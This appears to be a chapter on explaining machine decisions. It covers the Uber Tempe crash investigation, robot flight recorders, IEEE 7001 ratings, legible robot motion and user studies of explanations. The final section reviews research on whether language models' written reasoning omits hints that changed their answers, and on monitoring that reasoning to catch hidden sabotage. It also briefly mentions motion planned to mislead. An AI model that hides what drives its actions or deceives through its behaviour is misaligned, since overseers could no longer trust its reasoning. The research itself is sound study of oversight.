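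The best chance of avoiding the crash came in the four seconds before the delay, when the software kept discarding the record of where Herzberg had been. A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that braking immediately, without the delay, would have reduced the impact speed only to about 31 mph, because Uber limited how hard the car could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, the same calculation gives about 22 mph, which is much less dangerous to a pedestrian.

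The log shows that before the car detected the emergency, it had begun to slow for a right turn at the next junction. A witness might have thought it was braking for the pedestrian.

### The operator and the company

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She told investigators that her own phone was in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet computer just before the crash. The tablet's log showed that she hadn't touched it for 19 minutes, and records from a streaming service showed that her account had been playing a television show throughout the trip. A camera inside the car recorded her looking down 23 times in the last three minutes. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond.

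Uber had made such a lapse more dangerous by switching off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the encounter with a real Volvo and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed a great deal before hitting it.

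About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It rarely reviewed videos of its operators and had no safety division. The Board also listed Arizona's weak oversight of testing as a contributing factor, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

Uber's cars had driven this 11.2-mile loop about 50,000 times, or some 560,000 miles. As the Waymo figures showed, that is far too little to establish anything about deaths. After the crash, operators told investigators that they had encountered people crossing outside crosswalks during earlier tests. Uber had trained them for this. An engineer could have found the fault before anyone died by comparing that training with the software's list of goals, which had none for people crossing outside crosswalks.

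### What made the reconstruction possible

Apart from its last alert, the car gave no account of what it was doing. Engineers were able to reconstruct its decisions from records largely because the software had separate stages with named outputs. They saw that the software predicted "standing still" after every change of classification except the last, and traced this to the rule that discarded the tracking history.

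The table doesn't show why the software took a woman with a bicycle for a vehicle, but investigators could recommend a remedy without knowing this. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed, which helps even if the classifications are wrong. Debugging access can therefore be useful even when parts of the system remain opaque, as long as engineers can see what each part passes to the next.

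The log also covered the whole trip, including about 39 minutes on public roads. Volvo's own control units kept only 8 to 15 seconds of data, which investigators used to check Uber's figures for the car's movements, and the two sources agreed. But Volvo's units recorded nothing about classifications or predicted paths, so the Board depended on Uber for those.

Uber cooperated with the investigation by supplying data and, when investigators asked, a playback of what the sensors had recorded. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical file from the investigation, lists the chief of staff of Uber's self-driving division as a member of the group that examined the software. This gave the Board access to people who understood the system, but the company under investigation also provided most of the evidence about its own software.

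Uber also ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. It reported that this version would have classified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the actual impact. The new version contained several changes, so the result doesn't show which of them would have saved her. Engineers would have had to add the changes to the old version one at a time to find out.

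A public explanation might say only that the software failed to predict that a woman was crossing and that the operator wasn't watching the road. Engineers couldn't fix anything with so little information, just as they couldn't with Coco's statement about its delivery robots in Chicago. Debugging access lets engineers investigate questions that the author of a public statement never considered, such as how the car would have behaved with Volvo's automatic braking switched on.

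The National Transportation Safety Board's report is public, but US law bars its use in a civil suit for damages over the crash. A bereaved family's lawyer may therefore learn exactly what happened from the report and still need the underlying data to prove it.

### When there are no named steps to read

An end-to-end model is a single learned network that turns sensor data into actions without separately built and named stages. *HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such models with robots built from separate modules, where people can read internal signals such as a planned path.

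If an end-to-end model had driven the car in Tempe, a complete log might have contained the camera images, the lidar measurements and the commands to the brakes and steering. Investigators could have established that the sensors picked up Herzberg in time and that the car didn't brake hard. But they would have had no list of classifications or predicted paths, and might not have been able to tell whether the car was slowing for her or for the turn.

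However, the staged design that made the worst fault in Uber's software easy to find also made it possible. The fault arose between two named stages, because the predictions depended on a label that kept changing. An end-to-end model has no such boundary and might have kept track of the pedestrian's movement.

Engineers investigating an end-to-end model would probably start by replaying the recorded sensor data through the same version of the network and checking whether it issues the same commands. If it does, they can repeat the moment and save every number the network computes, including those the car never stored. If the network has a memory, they also need enough earlier data to reconstruct its contents. Once the network does something different, such as braking, they need a simulator, because the recorded images still show the view from a car that didn't brake.

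Investigators can then change the inputs, for example by removing the bicycle from the recording, moving Herzberg onto a crosswalk or brightening the scene. If the network brakes when the bicycle is removed, the bicycle contributed to the failure. But several causes may act together, and testing every combination of ten such changes takes 1,024 runs. The network might also respond to some trace of the editing.

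Engineers could also use a probe, a small program trained to read one particular fact from a network's internal numbers. They could collect thousands of scenes, half of them with somebody crossing the road, and train the probe to distinguish the two halves using only those numbers. If it also works on new scenes, they can run it on the replay of the crash. If the probe indicates a person crossing four seconds before impact, that suggests the network had detected the pedestrian and the fault came later. If it indicates nobody, that suggests detection failed, though the network may have held the information in a form the probe couldn't read.

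A successful probe shows that information is present in the network, but not that the network used it. To test that, engineers alter the numbers the probe reads and see whether the braking changes. (A concept layer such as CW-Net builds a similar reading into the decision itself, though its labels may be wrong.)

These methods can reveal a lot, but somebody has to think of the right thing to test. The investigators in Tempe could read in the log that the classification kept changing, without having to suspect it first.

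Named modules don't guarantee a good explanation either. Love and colleagues gave a home-assistance robot a separate explanation program for each of its modules, such as navigation and speech. A selector sends each question to the program for the module that failed. In tests on 180 combinations of situation and question, this design identified the true cause significantly more often than two simpler designs, one of which used a single language model to explain the whole robot.

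The same selector might have chosen the wrong module in Tempe. Uber's software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, since the stages were working as Uber had programmed them. When the selector finds no failed module, it has a language model choose one based on the wording of the question. "Why didn't you stop?" could lead it to choose the brakes when the fault was in the predictions. Love and colleagues recommend that robots continuously log important events from sensing, decisions and movement, because these records can help explain causes that nobody anticipated.

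### A flight recorder for robots

In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box", a robot's equivalent of an aircraft flight recorder. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* describes a device that would also record the internal states of a robot's "ethical governor", which checks whether the robot's actions are ethically acceptable. An investigator could then follow the steps that led to a wrong decision. The paper leaves open which data to record, how often and over what period.

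According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), an aircraft recorder typically keeps the most recent 17 to 25 hours of data, while a car's may keep as little as the last 30 seconds. In Tempe, a 30-second recording would have included all of the system's classifications of Herzberg. But it would have missed that about 23 minutes earlier, on the same stretch of road, the operator had looked down for 26.5 seconds. That evidence helped to show that the operator's inattention was more than a momentary lapse.

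*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a first draft of an open standard for data recorders in robots. The standard covers sensor data, movements and control decisions, and is meant for near misses as well as accidents. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes one practical trial of the proposal, a staged accident with a volunteer wearing a powered upper-body frame. Other volunteers acted as investigators. They interviewed the wearer and the witnesses and compared their accounts with the recorder's data, as the Tempe investigators had compared the operator's account with the tablet's log. A staged accident is a good test of whether people can use the data, but it can't show whether a company with something to lose would hand the data over.

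Winfield argued in Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 2* (2017) that it should be illegal to operate an autonomous system without a recorder, and that it should always be possible to find out why a system made a particular decision. A recorder alone can't guarantee such an explanation, because replaying an end-to-end model's recorded data may not reveal the reason for its decision. Some AI agents write out their reasoning, which gives investigators more to examine, but the text may not reflect how the agent reached its decision.

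### Rating a robot under IEEE 7001

*IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (Winfield, Watson and colleagues, 2022) is the final version of IEEE's draft standard on transparency, IEEE 7001. On the draft's scale of 0 to 5, a machine complies if it reaches level 1 for just one of the five groups. In their paper on the draft, Winfield and colleagues therefore warn that it would be misleading to say a system complies without giving its level for each group.

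For users, level 1 is a manual and level 2 is an interactive simulation. At level 3, users can ask the system "why did you just do that?", and at level 4 they can ask "what would you do if…?" The draft does not define level 5. A maker can provide a higher level for users without the lower ones, but for investigators each level includes those below it.

As an example, the paper rates RoboTED, an imaginary teddy bear with cameras for eyes, an internet connection and a chatbot.

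| Group | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | Manual for parents and an interactive online guide |
| General public | 1 | Announces that it is a robot when it starts or wakes |
| Safety certifiers | 2 | Toy safety certificate, with descriptions of the system and its validation |
| Accident investigators | 2 | Log of sensor inputs, user commands and movements |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | Ethical risk assessment that they can read |

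The original design had no log, which would have made an accident almost impossible to investigate. The rating assumes the maker has added one.

The investigators' scale suits the Tempe car less well. Uber's log included classifications, predictions and plans, and the company helped investigators play it back. That comes close to levels 4 and 5, which require the reasons for decisions and tools for viewing the log. But level 3 requires the log to follow an open or industry standard. If Uber used its own format, as seems likely for experimental software, the car would have been at level 2, the same as the teddy bear, even though investigators had most of what they needed. A common format would be more useful if a manufacturer were less helpful.

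Level 4 would also be hard to meet with an end-to-end model, in this case because the model produces no separate reasons to log. Winfield and colleagues think rating such systems is still worthwhile, especially when it exposes gaps like this.

### Trade secrets, privacy and cost

A manufacturer may object that rivals could learn a good deal about how its software works from detailed logs of its classifications and failures. One reply is that investigators can have the data without competitors getting them. After the Tempe crash, Uber gave the Board a comprehensive dataset, and the Board published selected parts, including the braking limits and the rule about tracking history. This protects some secrets, but outsiders have to trust the Board's selection. Winfield and colleagues also raise a security concern, since hiding how a system works is often a first defence against attackers. Storing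 the logs securely reduces that risk, but it grows with each person given access.

Privacy is harder to protect without losing evidence. A delivery robot's cameras record people in the street, and RoboTED's explanations could reveal things about the child who owns it. The same paper's hospital cleaning robot keeps a log with no personal data, which may be enough for such a simple machine. In Tempe, though, the evidence about the operator came from a camera pointed at her and from records of what she was watching. A log without personal data would have left the Board with much less evidence for its main finding about the cause. Overwriting recordings after a few hours, and opening them only after an accident or a near miss, would protect most people's privacy while keeping this kind of evidence.

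The amount of storage needed depends mainly on what the recorder keeps. Suppose a car logs the classification and predicted path of 100 objects ten times a second, at 100 bytes each. The 39 minutes in Tempe would take up about 234 megabytes, which fits easily on a cheap memory card. Raw images from eleven cameras take up far more. An end-to-end model has no short list of classifications to store, so engineers need the raw data for a replay. A company could save space by keeping raw data only around collisions, hard braking and operator takeovers, but it would then lose the raw data from near misses in which the software didn't react.

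Building logs also costs money in engineering time. Winfield and colleagues think that a basic log of inputs and movements would be easy to build, but that recording the reasons for decisions requires access to internal processes that a robot's control software doesn't normally provide. They would require more of makers when the risk is higher. Their example of a hospital cleaning robot needs no record of its reasons, partly because it doesn't learn.

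## What helps people predict a robot that reaches, grasps and opens bottles

Recorders help people after an accident, but someone working beside a robot arm needs to know what it will do next and has no time to read a log. Researchers have tried to help by changing how the arm moves and by adding displays or sentences that explain its actions.

The experiments measure three outcomes: trust, which people usually rate on a scale; correct prediction, or whether the robot does what people expect; and joint performance, or how well the person and the robot do a task together. One can rise without the others. For example, a person may trust a robot without being able to predict what it will do, or distrust it because they are certain it will drop the glass.

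### Predictable paths and legible paths

Suppose a robot arm is about to pick up either a mug or a bottle from a table. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two qualities that its motion might have. Predictable motion matches what an observer expects when she already knows the goal, which here is the object the arm will pick up. Legible motion lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly and confidently.

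Both definitions assume that people expect efficient movement. Each path *ξ* has a cost *C*(*ξ*), such as its length, and the observer expects the cheapest path to the goal. The more a path costs, the less predictable it is:

predictability(*ξ*) = e^(−*C*(*ξ*))

For legibility, suppose the hand has moved from its starting point *S* to a point *Q*. The probability that an observer gives to a goal *G* is then

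P(*G* | *S*→*Q*) ∝ P(*G*) × e^(*V*(*S*, *G*) − *C*(*S*→*Q*) − *V*(*Q*, *G*))

P(*G*) is how likely the observer thought goal *G* was before the hand moved, and *V* is the cost of the lowest-cost path between two points. The exponent is the negative of the detour, the extra cost of reaching *G* through *Q* instead of directly. The observer therefore doubts that the hand is going to the mug if its route so far would be a strange way to get there.

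A path's legibility is the average probability of the true goal *G*\* over the whole movement, which lasts for a time *T*:

legibility(*ξ*) = ∫ P(*G*\* | path up to *t*) *f*(*t*) d*t* / ∫ *f*(*t*) d*t*, with *f*(*t*) = *T* − *t*

The weight *f* is largest at the start, so a path scores better if it reveals the goal early.

The two qualities conflict in the following example. The robot's hand starts at the edge of the table, and both objects are 40 cm further in, with the mug 10 cm to the left and the bottle 10 cm to the right. The observer starts with even odds and treats a goal as less likely by a factor of e for every 5 cm of detour on the way to it. The robot takes the straight path to the bottle. When the hand is 20 cm in, it has made no detour if it is going to the bottle and a detour of 4.4 cm if it is going to the mug. The odds on the bottle are therefore e^(4.4/5), or about 2.4 to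 1.

If the hand swings out to the right, through a point 20 cm forward and 15 cm to the side, its detour is 4.4 cm if it is heading for the bottle but 15.8 cm if it is heading for the mug. The odds that it is reaching for the bottle rise to nearly 10 to 1.

| Path to the bottle | Length | Predictability (straight path = 1) | Probability of the bottle at 20 cm in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 41.2 cm | 1 | 71% |
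| Through a point 15 cm to the right | 45.6 cm | 0.42 | 91% |
| Through a point 40 cm to the right | 80.8 cm | 0.0004 | 97% |

A considerate person reaching across a crowded table might take the bent path. It is less predictable than the straight one, because someone who already knew the hand was going to the bottle would wonder why it curved.

The last row shows where the formula goes wrong. Because it assumes that the hand is going to one of the two objects, it counts an absurd swing as even better evidence for the bottle, when a real observer would start to suspect a fault. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, therefore limit how far the planner may stray from what people expect. In their studies with novices, legibility increased up to that limit, but paths that went beyond it confused people and made them less sure of the robot's intention.

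### What motion can tell people without words

To test the distinction, Dragan and colleagues made videos of a dot, a person and a two-armed robot called HERB, each reaching for one of two objects that stood close together. Each had a predictable path and a legible one. The researchers recruited 432 people online. Some learned the goal, drew the path they expected, watched the video, and rated from 1 to 7 how well it matched. Others watched without knowing the goal and stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew it.

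The results supported the claim that the two qualities can conflict. The exception was HERB, whose direct path had no clear advantage in predictability, perhaps because people had no firm idea of how such an arm would move. The videos tested only prediction, and nobody had to trust the robot or work with it.

In *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) had people do a physical task with a robot. Her results suggest that predictable and legible motion improved task performance and fluency, and that people reported more trust or comfort. This is the best evidence here that a robot can be understandable without stating reasons, because the study measured joint performance as well as opinions.

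People can infer the robot's goal from how it moves. If the arm curves to the right, they can tell that it is reaching for the bottle, but not why it selected the bottle instead of the mug. Often they don't need to know, because a colleague who wants the mug can take it. But if the arm keeps selecting the wrong object, an engineer can't learn the cause from its motion.

The method also needs a goal before the movement starts, so that the planner can compare it with the alternatives. An end-to-end model may not store such a goal, so its engineers would have to train it to move legibly. With twenty objects on the table instead of two, swinging away from one object may bring the robot closer to another.

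A robot's motion can also mislead people, even if the robot says nothing false. Dragan extends the same mathematics to deception, in which the planner picks a path that suggests the wrong goal. For example, an arm could start towards the mug and then take the bottle.

### A robot that learned to open medicine bottles

A hand that pushes down on a childproof cap while twisting it looks almost the same as a hand that only twists. Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019) chose medicine bottles for this reason in *A tale of two explanations*. An observer can't learn everything from the movement because the force that unlocks the cap doesn't show on video.

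People wearing a glove with 26 force sensors opened three kinds of bottle, 64 times in all. One had an ordinary cap, one needed a push and a twist, and one needed a pinch in the right places. The robot learned two things from these recordings:

- The touch model is a neural network. It converts the forces on the robot's gripper into the equivalent for a human hand, and then predicts what a person would do next. The conversion is necessary because the gripper has a different shape from a hand and far fewer sensors.
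- The action grammar is a set of rules and probabilities for the order of the steps, such as grasp, push, twist and pull. It works much as grammar does in a sentence, where some words can follow others and some can't.

A planner combines the touch model and the grammar by choosing, at each step, the action that best fits both the forces on the gripper and the sequence so far. It uses both because the touch model can fail to track which step a long task has reached, and the grammar has no information about whether the cap has come loose.

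The team tried three versions of the robot, 31 times on each of five bottles, two of which it had never encountered. The version that combined the touch model and the grammar succeeded significantly more often than either alone. Those two did not differ detectably overall, but the touch model did better on the bottle that needed a pinch, and the grammar did better on the new bottles.

### What five groups of people learned from it

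Edmonds and colleagues then showed videos of the robot to students and analysed the answers of 150 of them, in five groups. Everybody watched the robot open a bottle once and fail once. The first group saw only the video. The second also saw an action display, which showed the robot's planned steps as it worked. The third saw the video with a force display, a picture of the gripper that turned from green to red as the force increased. The fourth saw both displays. The fifth got a short text after each video, which said, for example, that the key actions were three pushes and three twists.

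The students rated their trust in the robot's ability to open a bottle from 0 to 100. Then they watched a new, successful attempt without any explanation and predicted each next step from a list of eight. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

| Group | Trust rating | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Video only | 71.7 | 48.1% |
| Force display | 75.7 | 54.1% |
| Text summary | 70.1 | 59.3% |
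| Action display | 81.9 | 64.1% |
| Both displays | 82.6 | 64.4% |

The action display, alone or with the force display, raised both trust and prediction accuracy above those of the video-only group. The force display alone did not significantly raise either. The text group predicted the robot better than the video-only group did but had the lowest average trust of all the groups. Trust and correct prediction should therefore stay separate, although Edmonds and colleagues count correct prediction as a second measure of trust.

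The evidence for better prediction is also firmer than the evidence for more trust, although the study's subtitle is about trust. The researchers compared five groups in pairs, using the usual 5% false-positive threshold for each comparison. A strict correction for the ten possible pairs would lower that threshold to 0.5%. The gains in prediction from the action display and from both displays together would still be significant (*p* = 0.004 and 0.002), but the two gains in trust (*p* = 0.027 and 0.019) and the text group's gain in prediction (*p* = 0.036) would not.

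More trust isn't necessarily better. All five groups watched the same robot succeed once and fail once, so a rating ten points higher doesn't reflect a better robot, and it may be more or less accurate. In *Why is my robot behaving like that?* (Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson, 2016), trust is well calibrated when a user has a mental model of the system, relies on it within its abilities, and knows its limits. *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* (2020) recommends measuring behaviour, such as whether people rely on the robot, alongside ratings. In the bottle study, the students never had to decide whether to let the robot open a bottle.

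Timing may account for some of the difference between the text and the display, because the text came at the end and the display ran during the attempt. Another weakness is that the researchers wrote the texts themselves from the robot's plan.

### The best explanation left out half the robot

The touch model contributed about as much to the robot's success as the grammar did, and more on the hardest cap. But adding the force display to the action display hardly helped people, raising trust by 0.7 points and correct predictions by 0.3 percentage points. Edmonds and colleagues conclude that the parts of a robot that best foster trust are not necessarily the parts that make it perform best, and that designers need to combine both.

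The force display might do even worse with the general public, because the researchers excluded 13 students who failed a test of whether they understood it.

The action display is faithful to the robot's planning because the planner uses the grammar. But if the robot pinches the cap in the wrong place, the display will still correctly show "pinch". An engineer looking for the mistake would need the force readings that the students found unhelpful. Theodorou and colleagues warn, however, that showing everything to everybody could make a system unusable.

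### When seeing the formula made mistakes harder to correct

A readable system can overload people even when it is very simple. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a program. Its formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only its answers. In three of the experiments, some people got a version with eight features instead of two. The predictions were the same on nearly all the flats, so differences between the groups came from the presentation.

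The researchers measured several things that people tend to lump together as understanding:

- **Prediction of the program.** People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at estimating what the program would say.
- **Reliance.** They followed its advice no more closely than people who saw only the answers of the eight-feature version. In the first experiment they reported slightly more confidence in it, but they didn't act on that confidence.
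- **Correction of errors.** One flat had a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The program priced it $700,000 above a one-bathroom flat of the same size, which is plainly too much. People who saw a formula corrected this less than people who didn't.

The last result is surprising because a person who can see "$350,000 for each bathroom" has all the information she needs to notice the mistake. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers distracted people from the flat itself. People who saw no formula seem to have wrongly assumed that the program would account for the odd layout. They expected it to give a lower price than it did, and this mistake may have helped them settle on a sensible price of their own.

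The harm from transparency didn't appear in every experiment. In the third, participants wrote down their own estimates for all the flats before they heard about the program, and those who saw a formula corrected errors about as well as the others. In the fourth, a warning that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms removed the difference between the groups. A robot could easily use either remedy. It could ask the operator what she would do and only then show its plan, or it could flag a cap unlike any it has handled.

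These experiments also measured how well people and the program performed together. On ordinary flats, people with the program made better estimates than people without it, but they would have done even better by copying its answers. On another flat with more bathrooms than bedrooms, people with the program did worse than people without it.

Seeing the formula distracted the paid volunteers, but engineers still have reason to disclose formulas. The researchers could design a precise test of the program, the flat with three bathrooms, only because they had read the formula and knew where it would fail. The volunteers also worked on only one task, which involved prices rather than moving machines, and experts might cope better with the detail.

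### Wrong reasons for good driving

The pricing formula accurately described how the program worked. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) tested explanations that were wrong. They showed 232 people simulated drives, such as a car passing a cyclist or slowing for a pedestrian in fog. Each drive came in three versions, with identical, lawful driving but different explanations. The car's explanation gave the correct action and reason, the correct action but the wrong reason, or the wrong action and reason.

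*Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) reports the same study and gives people's average comfort with relying on the car as 4.59 with correct explanations, 3.48 with some error and 2.71 with the most error. People also rated the car's driving ability lower when its explanations were wrong, even though it drove exactly the same way. Errors had a larger negative effect when the situation seemed more dangerous.

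These are measures of trust and preference. Participants neither predicted the car's next move nor drove with it. Every version included an explanation, so the study can't show whether a correct explanation is better than none. Each person also saw all three versions of a drive, which probably made the errors more noticeable than they would be on a real journey.

Whether the lower ratings were a mistake depends on the car's design. A wrong explanation from a post hoc program reveals little about the driving, but an odd reading from something like Motional's concept layer may indicate a fault. Passengers can't tell which design a car uses unless somebody tells them.

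The participants could catch the errors because most people know something about driving. Kaufman and colleagues describe earlier research in which non-experts tended to miss wrong explanations and believed the system anyway. People trust a car somewhat less when it gives a false reason for turning left, but a patient may trust diagnostic software just as much after it gives a false reason for a diagnosis, because the patient can't check it.

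### Shorter answers and earlier warnings

A contrastive explanation covers only why a machine did one thing instead of another. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, studies such explanations in programs that choose among written plans, as the rover in the nuclear store does. In his example, an agent fetches coffee. When asked why it got its own staff card, it lists six factors, including that a colleague, Ann, was out of her office. When asked why it got its own card instead of a colleague's, it lists only two: that it had a card and that its program ranks using its own card above borrowing one.

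Winikoff generated 1,000 random plans to see how much shorter contrastive explanations are than full ones. As the full explanations grew beyond about ten factors, the typical contrastive explanation stayed roughly the same length.

He then described a pancake robot and a search-and-rescue drone to volunteers, who got a full explanation, a contrastive one or none. After he removed careless and inconsistent answers, 104 people remained. People trusted both machines more after contrastive explanations than after full ones, with median ratings about half a point higher on a five-point scale. But neither kind increased trust significantly compared with no explanation. In two of the six situations, people who got the full explanation were less likely than those who got none to believe the machine had done the right thing.

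Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or complicated. He regards the two systems as trustworthy, so the drop in confidence is undesirable here, though it would be welcome if the reasons had exposed a bad decision.

In one situation, people preferred the full explanation to the short, contrastive one. The contrastive explanation said why the robot had turned the pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, but left out that the pancake was ready to turn, which may have been what people wanted to know. A robot that guesses which alternative someone has in mind can easily guess wrong, so Winikoff proposes letting people name the alternative themselves.

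The study asked people whether they understood the machine, not whether they could predict what it would do. Self-rated understanding is a weak substitute for prediction, since people misjudge the causes even of their own choices, as the shoppers with the identical stockings did. Contrastive explanations improved this self-rated understanding in only one of the six situations. Winikoff also cites a study of driverless cars in which they didn't improve understanding but did help people decide who was accountable for a collision or near miss.

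The timing of an explanation may matter as much as its length. LeMasurier (2024) compared a robot that explains a failure afterward with one that predicts the problem and explains it beforehand. People trusted the robot that gave early warnings more, thought it more intelligent, and found its explanations clearer and better timed. These results are also ratings, but an early warning has an obvious practical advantage because a person can still move an obstacle.

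### Whether people and robots work better together

Employers and patients would care most about better teamwork, but few of these experiments measured it. *Explainable robotic systems* (2020), a review, describes a simulated human-robot task in which explanations improved both trust and the team's performance. Dragan's physical task suggests that the way a robot moves can also help. In the experiment with flats, however, people who saw how the program worked were no more accurate on ordinary cases and less accurate on a strange one.

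The difference may be in what people could do with the information. A worker who sees that the arm is going for the bottle can immediately reach for the mug. Someone who reads that a bathroom adds $350,000 still has to notice that three bathrooms are too many for one bedroom, work out how far off the price is, and overrule the program. An explanation seems more likely to improve the work when it points to a particular action while there is still time to take it.

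A factory choosing between a legible arm and an arm with a display could have people work beside each one, include some trials in which the arm makes a mistake, and count the finished tasks, the collisions and the mistakes that people caught. A trust questionnaire at the end would show whether people liked the arm, and the factory could compare the answers with the counts to see whether they were right to trust it.

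## AI agents that write out their reasoning

In the experiments with robots, researchers decided what information the displays and sentences would give people, but many AI systems now write their own accounts of their reasoning. A language model is a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to write by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Its chain of thought is the text in which it works through a problem before it answers or acts. A software agent is a language model that can also take actions, such as sending emails, running programs or buying tickets.

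Suppose somebody asks an agent to book the cheapest train that reaches Leeds before a ten o'clock meeting. Before buying a ticket, the agent might write in its chain of thought that the cheapest train arrives at 10:20 and the next cheapest at 9:35, so it should book the second. Anybody who wonders why it didn't book the cheapest train can read the reason there.

This written reasoning looks much like the explanation people ask machines for. The model writes it in ordinary language before acting, so it isn't post hoc. It also isn't limited to a fixed list of concepts, as Motional's concept layer was. The text can influence the action too, because each new word depends on everything the model has written so far, including the line about arriving at 10:20.

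### Why the text can leave out a cause

The model performs an enormous number of calculations on unlabeled values to produce each word. A factor can influence the action through those calculations without appearing in the text. For example, if training had given the agent a slight preference for one train company, that preference could decide a close choice even if the text discussed only prices and arrival times.

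Training doesn't prevent a model's written reasoning from leaving out some of what led to its answer. Developers typically give the model problems with checkable answers and reward it when the final answer is right. This makes text that leads to right answers more common, whether or not it is complete.

A model's written reasoning might even have no effect on its answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by inserting mistakes into a model's reasoning, or paraphrasing it, and checking whether the answer changed. The answers depended heavily on the reasoning in some tasks and very little in others. Larger models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks. The results are a poor guide to current models because the study was done before developers began training models specifically to reason at length, but the method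 is still useful.

### The hint test

The best-known test of newer models comes from Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, who published it in 2025. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated it on other models. His version has four steps:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question. Suppose it chooses B.
2. It gets the same question with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a line saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
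3. If the model now chooses C, the researcher counts the hint as having influenced it, and otherwise sets the case aside.
4. A judge reads the chain of thought from the second run and decides whether it acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is how often a model's chain of thought acknowledges a hint that changed its answer. Young reports that Chen and colleagues found a rate of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

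Young tested twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. The hints influenced 10,276 answers. The overall rate was about 70%, but it varied widely between models and between two ways of judging the text.

| Model | Judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Judged by keywords, then three other models |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | 84.9% | 94.7% |
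| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 66.5% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash (ByteDance) | 39.7% | 37.1% |

DeepSeek-R1's rise from 39% to 75% doesn't show that the model became more candid. Young used more explicit hints, his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements, and DeepSeek may have updated the model in the meantime. He tested no closed models, so his study provides no new figure to compare with Claude's 25%.

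The choice of judge matters because a model can mention a hint without admitting that it relied on it. Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint, while a keyword search accepted any text that contained certain phrases. If a model mentioned the professor, claimed to work the problem out independently and then arrived at the professor's answer, its text would pass the keyword search but could fail with Claude. For hints about the professor, the rate was 97% with the keyword search and 54% with Claude.

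Claude judged that the models acknowledged a hint least often (36%) when it was presented as their own answer from an earlier conversation, and most often (79%) when it came from unauthorised access to the answer key. Larger models acknowledged hints about as often as smaller ones.

A user who reads only the final answer learns much less. A rougher keyword count found signs of the hint in about 88% of the chains of thought but 29% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%, so its reasoning would be useful to an engineer who could read it, but a customer who saw only the answers would learn nothing about the hint.

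Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test confuses omission with unfaithfulness. A model's calculations run in parallel across a large network, so any account in sentences has to compress them. Many of the texts that fail the hint test pass other measures of faithfulness, and in some models more than half do.

Their objection is a fair warning against calling such texts worthless, but it is less persuasive when somebody wants to know why the model chose C instead of B. The hint led the model to choose C, so a text that omits the hint doesn't explain the choice, even if the rest is accurate. Similarly, the shoppers who chose among identical stockings talked about quality and never mentioned position.

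### When a model has to think on paper

Most people can multiply 7 by 8 in their heads but need paper for 487 times 936. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that language models have a similar limit. Nearly all leading models are transformers, a type of network that passes information through a fixed number of layers to produce each piece of text. If a problem takes more sequential steps than those layers allow, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back.

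Korbak and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a model's written reasoning might contain useful information. One is necessity, when the model can't do the task without writing. The other is propensity, when it could manage without writing but tends to write anyway. A model can lose this tendency more easily than it can get around a limit of its design. They expect many of the most serious harms, such as a long and carefully hidden act of sabotage, to require so much planning that the model must write some of it down.

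A model can take in the professor's hint that "the answer is C" without planning or writing anything, so the hint test examines the kind of influence that is easiest to leave out of its written reasoning.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) describes a test with harder hints. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, replaced the multiple-choice questions with difficult mathematics problems that models couldn't solve by guessing. Its researchers wrote 131 hints, some of which took work to decipher. In one, the answer was 4,002 plus the number of characters in a line of Latin.

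METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that were too hard for the models to use without writing. A model plausibly failed both to show its working and to mention the clue in only three of them. This is a looser standard than the hint test's. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", and a model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then later wonders what 16 plus 7 is. The text fails the strict standard because the model invented the dream, but a reader can still see how it got 23. By the strict standard, the models were unreliable even with hard clues.

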